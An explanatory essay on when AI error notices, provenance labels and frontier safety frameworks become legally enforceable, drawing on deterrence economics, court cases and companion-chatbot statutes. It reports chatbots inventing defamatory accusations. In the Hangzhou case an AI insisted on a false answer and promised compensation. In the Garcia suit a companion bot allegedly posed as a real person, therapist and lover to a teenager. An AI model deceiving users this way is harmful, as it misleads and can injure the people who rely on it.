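# When AI warnings, provenance labels and safety commitments become enforceable

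## What makes a warning, a label or a promise binding

AI companies warn users that their products' answers may be wrong, and they label the images, audio and video their systems generate so that other people can tell where a file came from. They also publish plans for testing their most capable models and responding to dangerous results. Courts and regulators can enforce some of these warnings, labels and plans but not others. Many are covered by a law that is hard to enforce because nobody outside the company could tell whether the company had broken it.

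An assurance is a statement that something is safe, genuine or under control, which the audience must take on trust. A binding constraint is a duty whose breach an outsider can detect and punish severely enough to matter to the party bound. "We test every model before release" is an assurance on a company blog, but it may become a binding constraint once a statute requires the company to keep its word and an inspector can read the test records.

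### A notice, a mark and a plan

The most familiar interface warning is a chatbot's notice that it can make mistakes. In its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can produce incorrect or misleading answers and asks them to verify important information elsewhere. OpenAI promises nothing about accuracy in this notice and leaves the checking to users. Few seem to do it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said consumers accept more than 90% of AI outputs without independent fact-checking, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

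Images made with ChatGPT carry two hidden provenance labels. One is Content Credentials, cryptographically signed data about a file's origin that follow the C2PA industry standard. The other is SynthID, a watermark inside the image itself. OpenAI explains that the watermark may survive a screenshot, while the signed data hold more detail. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images*, anyone who wants a visible mark has to ask the model for one. The labels are therefore mainly for software and for people who choose to check, who can upload an image to a public tool described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*. Through the label, OpenAI claims only that the file came from one of its systems. A missing mark proves little, since another company's generator may have made the picture or someone may have removed the mark.

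A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models and for what it will do when they reach stated danger levels. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the frameworks' main purpose as keeping risks at an acceptable level, chiefly catastrophic ones such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. Their readers are governments, customers, investors and rival developers. A framework makes a claim about the company's future conduct, which nobody can check by reading the document.

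### Five questions

Five questions separate an assurance from a binding constraint.

1. Is the duty specific enough for someone to breach it?
2. Can an outsider see a breach?
3. Is anyone entitled to act on it?
4. Does the consequence outweigh the gain?
5. Can the promisor rewrite the duty alone?

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades international agreements by obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (whether the rule defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security and human rights, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding, roughly like a voluntary AI safety framework. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was binding and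 precise but gave third parties almost no authority to apply it.

Precision matters less when delegation is strong. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is vague, but Abbott and colleagues still class it as close to fully hard law because courts have the authority to say what it means. A loosely worded duty can therefore bind if a court can interpret and enforce it, but without a court, usually no one can show that the duty was breached.

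Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out compliance. The second and fourth questions, on visibility and consequences, come from the economics of law enforcement. The fifth hardly arises with treaties, which one party cannot normally amend alone. It is central for company policies, because a company that can amend its own promise can avoid breaching it by changing it first.

### When breach pays

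Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a company that cares only about expected money, breach pays when

gain > chance of detection × chance of enforcement × penalty

where the chance of enforcement is the chance that, once somebody has noticed the breach, an authority or a claimant acts and wins.

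A hypothetical developer has promised eight weeks of outside testing before each release. Skipping the tests would bring in $5 million of earlier sales. If an outsider discovers the breach, there is a 50% chance that a successful case follows.

| Situation | Detection | Enforcement | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does a $5m breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 50% | $50m | $0.5m | Yes |
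| Legislature doubles the fine | 2% | 50% | $100m | $1m | Yes |
| Inspector can read test records | 40% | 50% | $50m | $10m | No |
| No outsider can ever find out | 0% | 50% | $1bn | $0 | Yes |

At 2% detection, each extra million dollars of fine adds only $10,000 to the expected cost of cheating. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter the developer.

Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection doubles the product in the formula, but a fine is limited by statute or by what the company owns, whereas detection that starts at 2% can rise twentyfold. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, set the right fine at h/p, where h is the harm and p is the probability of paying. In the starting case p is one in a hundred, so the fine would have to be a hundred times the harm.

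In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that only a third of corporate fraud comes to light in ordinary times. They based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients. Those were large listed companies with audited accounts. A broken promise about unaudited internal safety testing is probably less likely to be detected.

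Research on crime points to the same conclusion. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of the evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) adds that even draconian punishment deters poorly when offenders see only a slim chance of being caught. This evidence is about individual offenders, so it applies only loosely to firms with legal departments.

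A company that breaks a rule risks its reputation as well as a fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a company deciding whether to spend 100 million rupees a year complying with a data protection law. If it doesn't comply, it risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. With a 15% joint chance that a breach occurs and that the regulator detects and punishes it, the expected cost of not complying is 525 million rupees, so the company complies. It would do so at any chance above 2.9%. The fine in this model is ample, and the weak point is the regulator's capacity to find breaches. Reputational loss doesn't make up for that weakness, because customers can't punish a company for a breach they never hear about.

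Vague duties also weaken deterrence by making courts more likely to err, both in clearing violators and in punishing those who complied. Polinsky and Shavell show that both errors reduce deterrence, because the first lowers the expected penalty for breach and the second lowers the benefit of complying.

### How words become duties

The most direct way to make a statement binding is to require it by statute. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires machine-readable marks on generated content. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. A missing document is easy to spot, but a company can satisfy a bare duty to publish with a poor one. Normally only the public authority named in the statute can sue, unless the statute gives injured people a private right of action.

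A statute can go further and require the company to follow what it published, as SB 53 also does. The same authorities usually enforce this requirement, but their task is much harder because the breach happens inside the company.

Deception law applies to claims about AI without an AI-specific statute. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The agency treats express claims, and claims that significantly involve health or safety, as material without further proof. It need not show that anyone was deceived. A disclaimer does not necessarily correct a misleading message, since the FTC judges the overall impression and recognizes that many people never read the fine print. The FTC generally does not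 treat obvious exaggeration as deceptive, so "the safest AI ever built" may be less risky for a company than "we test every model for eight weeks".

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary on the pledges AI companies made in 2023, argues that the FTC could enforce them in this way, as it has done with privacy policies in hundreds of cases, most of which ended in settlements. Crowell & Moring's *Need a Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* reports that, in the FTC's view, a company cannot use its terms of service to override its privacy commitments. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement applying deception law to AI companies that secretly steer their systems' outputs; Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* stresses that the text was not final. Only the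 FTC can sue under the federal act, but state attorneys general enforce similar state laws, many of which also let consumers sue. Deception law does little about a company that promises nothing about testing. A statute that requires companies to make such a statement closes that gap.

Contract law binds a company to what it agreed with a particular customer, and generally only that customer can sue. A safety framework published on a company's website is usually not part of any contract. A hospital buying an AI system can negotiate a testing clause, but ordinary users get the company's standard terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the major developers' standard terms and found no assurances of quality, reliability or accuracy.

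Charity law applies where a nonprofit controls the developer, as with OpenAI. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, so a mission statement about safety can carry legal weight that a company slogan lacks. The state attorney general is the main enforcer, though directors can sometimes sue. Members of the public usually cannot.

Securities law prohibits false or misleading statements to investors about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case, and so can people who lost money buying or selling the company's shares. Because the law protects people only as investors, it gives no remedy to users harmed by the product.

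Product liability lets an injured person, or the family of someone who died, claim compensation for a defective product, provided the court treats the software as a product. A missing or inadequate warning can itself be the defect. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes an early test, a mother's wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, which a federal judge allowed to proceed. Injured people can also sue in negligence, for failure to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already have legal force in negligence cases, since US courts ask what practice was reasonable and not merely what was common. A developer that ignored a well-known standard, or perhaps its own framework, would have to explain why.

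The best way to enforce a promise depends largely on who has the relevant information. Polinsky and Shavell observe that private suits work when victims know who harmed them, as in contract and accident cases, and that public investigators are needed when they do not. Someone who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer knows whose chatbot it was, but users do not know when a developer has skipped a test. Liability for injury also begins only after the harm, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns. A penalty for the dangerous act itself can be much smaller and still deter, provided somebody can detect the act.

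### Following the rules and having good ones

That person is often an auditor, who can check two different things. Homewood and colleagues use the term "compliance review" for an outside check on whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough for the risk.

Suppose a framework requires a company to test every six months whether its model can help with biological weapons. A compliance reviewer looks for the test records, interviews the staff who ran the test and confirms the dates. For consistency, the reviewer may first turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. An adequacy reviewer asks whether six months is too long, whether the test would catch a dangerous model, and whether the danger threshold is set at the right level. A company with weak rules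 can pass the compliance review and still be less safe than a company that fails it under stricter rules.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its practices against both outside standards and its own policies. The criteria available for that evaluation are limited. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use, and standardised external audits do not exist.

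### The case for voluntary measures, and against

Legislators know less about advanced models than the companies do, and the models change faster than statutes. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma, because premature rules may entrench policies that do not work, while late ones leave the public exposed. Letting companies design their own practices and disclose the results draws on their expertise and produces evidence for later law. Even *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which strongly criticizes voluntary commitments, acknowledges that the leading developers invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required. Early practice also changes what a legislature can ask for, because once one company publishes detailed danger thresholds or hires an outside auditor, its rivals can no longer easily call such steps impractical.

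The objections concern whether developers will keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. The same critique finds that developers don't have to justify their safety decisions to any outside forum and that they revise their commitments alone. It also argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a market reason to follow. Brundage and colleagues add that, without outside checks, careless developers make safety claims similar to those of careful ones while spending less on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier pledges. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) goes further, using the legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how file-sharing networks got around copyright law to argue that technologies presented as safety measures can also help companies avoid existing rules or shape future ones.

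Speed and expertise are good reasons to let companies write the first version of a rule, but much weaker reasons to let them decide whether they kept it or change it the week before a release. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept this, since their approach pairs trust in the companies with government power to verify their claims. But a company that expects a regulator to hold it to its words has a reason to choose weaker ones, and a compliance review would pass the weaker wording.

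## Chatbot error warnings in court and in experiments

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes warns the user, and the company may be able to cite it in its defense if somebody sues. The notice does much less for a third person who is the subject of false output, because that person never sees it and cannot make the reader check the output.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first prominent American test was a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that both men were associated with. After several attempts, ChatGPT produced an entirely false summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl discovered this within about an hour and a half and never published the claim, according to the ABA Journal.

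Riehl had seen many warnings. In its court papers, OpenAI cited a line directly below the text box, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and another notice at login. The terms of use included an instruction to users to verify what they generated before publishing it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT also warned him during the conversation that it could not access the internet and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, which was before the lawsuit was filed.

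On May 19, 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds.

1. **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts.
2. **Fault.** Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent. He also could not show "actual malice", meaning knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard of whether it is, which US law requires when a public figure sues.
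3. **Damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he had not made the retraction request needed for punitive damages.

The warnings mattered to the first two. They helped show that Riehl had no reason to believe the output, and they counted as part of OpenAI's efforts to prevent harm from errors. Walters argued that releasing a system known to produce made-up information was negligent. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, because no developer could then operate a language model, however careful it was. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that OpenAI's expert called the company's precautions industry-leading and that Walters offered nobody to contradict him.

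The case does not hold that a disclaimer defeats a defamation claim. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes the three grounds as independent, so OpenAI would have won on damages alone. The first ground also depended heavily on who the reader was. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and had just received two signs that ChatGPT could not have read the document. An employer looking up a job applicant might have seen only the line below the text box. Goldman notes that if such disclaimers were sufficient by themselves, they would end this type of litigation. A Georgia trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and later courts have been less willing to rely on the warnings.

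### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A year earlier, Air Canada had lost a small-claims case in British Columbia over its chatbot's wrong advice. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page stating that the airline gave no reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week and was refused. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

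Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that the right answer was one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. A third defence, based on the airline's contract terms, failed because Air Canada never produced them.

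Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The decision mentions no error notice on the chatbot, so it leaves open whether one would have helped Air Canada avoid liability. With a notice, the airline could have argued that relying on the answer was unreasonable. But the tribunal said customers need not do the kind of checking that a notice such as "check important information" calls for, at least when the company is describing its own fares.

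Moffatt also differed from Walters in that the reader believed the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. The weakness of such claims is that the penalty is small. Few passengers will pursue C$650, and an airline that cared only about money might find it cheaper to pay occasional claims than to make its chatbot more accurate. The passenger in Moffatt could bring the case only because the tribunal charged C$125 in fees and didn't require a lawyer.

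### Later cases

In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim somewhat like Moffatt's. A user had asked an AI system about a university, and it gave the address of a campus that did not exist. When the user challenged the answer, the system insisted it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* reports that the court required proof of fault and of concrete damage. The court found no demonstrable harm and held that the AI could not make a promise on the developer's behalf. Neither side appealed, and Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes the judgment as final. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that legal experts see the ruling as a reason for developers to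 warn users about the limits of their systems. That advice makes sense under a fault-based rule because a warning is evidence that the developer took care.

German courts have been stricter. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) summarises a Hamburg ruling on Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had falsely stated that a German association received government money. The court held that operators are liable for such statements when they are publicly accessible.

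The fuller reasoning is in a Munich judgment of May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had associated a publisher with subscription scams, apparently by mixing it up with unrelated companies. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it contained claims found in none of the linked pages. At the hearing, Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but did not think it removed liability. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects it.

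Google had labelled the text as an AI overview, but the judges said nothing in it indicated that the content might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check. A company that displays a prominent warning could therefore argue that its case is different. But the judges also said the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link, and such a company would find that point awkward to answer.

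Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, which did not require proof of fault. The publisher can detect a violation by searching for its own name. The order is a much stronger constraint than a small-claims award, but it covers only the listed claims about two companies. It is an interim injunction, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting it.

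The conservative activist Robby Starbuck brought the most direct American challenge to the Walters defence when he sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that he had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped that case. Meta had settled with him in August 2025. The Google complaint lists 22 outputs, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

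In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, partly because its products warn users about accuracy. The judge refused on July 24, 2026, explaining that she could not tell how prominent the warning was at the time, what it said or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. She declined simply to accept Google's description of its own notices. The court in *Walters* had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence on those matters.

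Starbuck also alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 outputs appeared and that nothing changed. If he proves it, a general warning about errors will help Google much less, because a company that knows about a particular falsehood can hardly say that it took care by giving such a warning. The publisher in Munich had also complained first, by email and through Google's form, and the court noted that Google still had not compared the summary with its sources.

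The July ruling only allows Starbuck's case to continue. At this stage, Delaware courts ask whether a plaintiff could possibly succeed, and the judge accepted for now even Starbuck's allegation that false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a figure he says came from Google's own AI. Starbuck will later have to identify actual people who received the statements.

### When a safer design was available

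Defamation and misrepresentation law mostly concerns reputations and money. Product liability covers physical injury, and there a warning protects the company less if the company could have removed the danger.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of US law that many courts follow, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A warning does not substitute for that alternative, because some users will not read the warning and others will forget it or be careless. For example, if a saw could easily have had a blade guard, its maker cannot leave the guard off and print "keep hands away" on the handle instead.

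Suppose a health chatbot occasionally recommends ten times the safe dose of a common drug. If the developer could have checked doses against a standard database at modest cost, a warning about possible mistakes would not normally excuse failing to do so. If no practical change would have prevented the error, the dispute is about whether the warning was clear enough for someone deciding how much medicine to take. This differs from the argument that failed in Walters. The claimant must identify a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used, but need not argue that every error makes the developer liable. Identifying such a design for a language model will usually require expert evidence and access to the developer's internal tests.

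Courts differ in how they apply the rule. Some still draw on the earlier *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which allowed sellers to assume that people would read and heed a warning. Others ask what an ordinary consumer would expect, and a prominent warning may lower that expectation.

Courts also disagree on whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey's product liability statute. In the Character.AI case, the Florida judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expression in its answers. That distinction is hard to apply when a chatbot gives a wrong dose, because the error is both part of an answer's content and a result of how the developer built the system. The Hangzhou court classed AI-generated content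 as a service. The EU's 2024 product liability directive settles the question there by expressly including software, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

A case pending in California could test the rule. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

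### Do users act on warnings?

Courts that credit a warning assume that a reasonable person responds to it. Experiments give that assumption partial support.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer against two other ways of making people more careful. Their 400 online participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. Each person answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again, which let the researchers see who had changed a right answer to a wrong one. One version of the advice came with a disclaimer, another highlighted uncertain parts, and a third left the final answer for the reader to work out. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following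 or ignoring the model's advice.

More specific wording seems to work better. In a preregistered experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 participants answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of the wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

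*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers with users' confidence in them. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, users judged its accuracy better.

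So a warning works best when it appears with the doubtful answer and is absent, or weaker, elsewhere. A permanent line below the text box cannot do this, because it is the same for a correct answer and an invented one. All three studies used short tasks with paid or recruited participants, who may be more attentive than frequent chatbot users. The studies still suggest that the Georgia court had better reason to rely on ChatGPT's statements that it could not open the document than on the general notices.

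### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Warnings inside answers have been disappearing. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions to models from five developers, three times each, and counted how often the replies included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was 26.3% for models from 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

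The years are the models' release dates. The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025, and the 2022 figure rests on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The decline also appears among OpenAI's models alone. GPT-4 included a disclaimer in 16.5% of its answers, GPT-4 Turbo in 14.7% and GPT-4.5 in none. Even the oldest model was inconsistent, adding disclaimers to 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous.

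For medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the study reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the study's results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and a simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. That would still be a decline from 2023, but a smaller one than the study reports.

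Sharma and colleagues defined warnings narrowly and did not count advice to see a doctor, although for many patients that advice is more useful. They also tested the models through the interface for software developers, so they would have missed any fixed notice in the consumer apps. The tested models are several generations old, so the figures cannot be taken to describe current products.

Sharma and colleagues could not establish why disclaimers declined, because developers do not publish how these features work. One innocent explanation is that the models improved. Across the image tests, models with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Using fewer disclaimers can also make sense because people learn to skip one that appears on every answer.

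Outsiders can easily spot a missing disclaimer, unlike a skipped safety test, but leaving it out breached no duty. The developers had added the warnings voluntarily and could drop them from one model to the next without telling anybody. Companies have good reason to keep the line below the text box, because it has almost no downside and has already helped OpenAI win a case. A warning inside the answer interrupts the product and makes it look less capable. Unless a statute requires that warning, as some now do for notices that a companion chatbot is an AI, the main pressure to keep it is the chance that an injured user will sue over its absence.

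## Notices and safety duties for companion chatbots

A companion chatbot maintains a relationship with its user as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Legislators first required disclosure because they worried that people might mistake software for a human. They have since begun to regulate how the software behaves, partly because people become attached to chatbots they know are artificial.

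California's SB 1001, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to deceive that person and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

California's SB 1001 requires proof of intent to deceive and of a commercial or electoral purpose. A companion app that openly advertises AI characters rarely meets these requirements, regardless of what the characters tell a teenage user. The law also has no enforcement provision of its own, so a public prosecutor would normally have to use the state's general Unfair Competition Law.

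### SB 243, duty by duty

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters whose replies are limited to the game, and simple voice assistants. The definition does not depend on how a company markets its product. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well.

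Operators must give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Unlike the duty in SB 1001, this one doesn't depend on the operator's intentions. But if the app makes it obvious that the chatbot is artificial, the operator owes adults no notice.

The duty about suicide goes further. An operator must maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and may not let the chatbot talk to users without one. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website. But the statute doesn't set a success rate that the protocol must meet, and only the operator can see how many suicidal users the protocol missed.

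Three more duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This last duty does not clearly cover sexual role-play in text, although such role-play features in the best-known lawsuit. The knowledge requirement weakens all three duties, because they apply to fewer users if the operator never asks about age.

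Every operator must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and state how many crisis referrals they issued. The enacted law does not require them to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts or how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and it does not require regular independent audits. An earlier version of the bill would have required all of these, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

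The number of referrals is a poor measure by itself. Suppose two platforms each have 1,000 suicidal users in a year, and one refers 900 of them to a crisis line while the other refers 100. The public data will show only the number of referrals, so a reader could easily conclude that the second platform has fewer users in danger.

### What a plaintiff must prove

SB 243 gives injured people a private right of action. They can seek a court order, attorney's fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A plaintiff has to prove that

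1. the defendant operated a companion chatbot as the law defines it;
2. the defendant breached a particular duty, which for the duties to minors includes knowing the user's age;
3. the plaintiff suffered an "injury in fact"; and
4. the injury resulted from the breach.

The plaintiff doesn't have to put a price on the injury. This matters most for claims as small as Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada, because a fixed minimum can add up. If 100,000 injured users each proved one violation, the operator would owe

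100,000 × 1 × $1,000 = $100 million.

The total could be even larger because the statute doesn't specify whether each missed reminder is a separate violation. At ten violations per user, the same group could claim $1 billion.

The need to prove injury is likely to reduce these figures. California courts have read "injury in fact" in the Unfair Competition Law to mean a concrete harm to the plaintiff personally, and if they read SB 243 the same way, a missing notice will not be enough by itself. Users who already knew the chatbot was software would also struggle to show that the missing notice caused an injury. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 users could prove an injury, the operator would owe $2 million. Class actions are also harder when injury and causation must be proved for each user, and many companies' terms require individual arbitration.

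No court appears to have decided a case under SB 243 by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how judges will count violations or how much evidence of injury they will require.

### New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, two months before California's. Its notice duty is simpler and broader. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell every user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human, whether or not anyone would have been fooled. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice need not be given more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user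 to a crisis service.

Users cannot sue under New York's AI companion law. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the attorney general can seek court orders and penalties of up to $15,000 per day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. If a court applied the maximum once for each day, an operator that gave no notices for a year would owe about $5.5 million, however many people used its app.

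That is far below California's theoretical $100 million, but the attorney general has much less to prove. An investigator can open an account, keep talking for three hours and record whether the notice appears, without needing an injured user to come forward. The penalty may still be small for a large company, and no company will face one unless the attorney general's office decides to spend time on the case.

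### Character.AI's notices and the Garcia suit

Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters, many of them created by other users. Before either state's law took effect, it displayed a reminder with every chat that everything the characters said was made up. In October 2024 it announced a revised notice that the AI was not a real person, and a notification after an hour on the platform. The company was already doing much of what the statutes would later require for notices.

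That same month Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of the characters. He reportedly knew that it was not a person. Garcia's complaint alleged that the app had presented itself to him as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, which would have contradicted the notice on the same screen.

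In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claims of negligence and deceptive practices and the product claims about the app's design. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. A ruling that it was protected would have helped companies challenge duties that limit what a chatbot may say. The judge did not decide whether the notices were adequate or whether the app caused Setzer's death.

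No jury decided those questions either. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five settled cases. The settlements may have compensated the families, but they left other developers without a ruling on how much protection a notice provides. Also in January, Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection law. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) mentions investigations by other states and by foreign regulators.

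The company made its biggest change in November 2025, when it stopped open-ended chats for users under 18. SB 243 had become law the previous month, but it was not yet in force and did not require anything so drastic. The company also faced lawsuits from families and questions from regulators at the time, so the change cannot be credited to any one of these pressures. Still, a wrongful-death claim exposes a company to damages that reflect the harm done, and adding another notice would not have removed that risk.

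### The sale of the platform and its chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while defending lawsuits and investigations.

Character.AI planned to sell its platform, including users' conversations, which can contain things people would not tell a friend. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the handling of user data. In early November, Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft sale contract left out all nine. On November 24, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset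 Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), objected that the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, with no safeguards for users.

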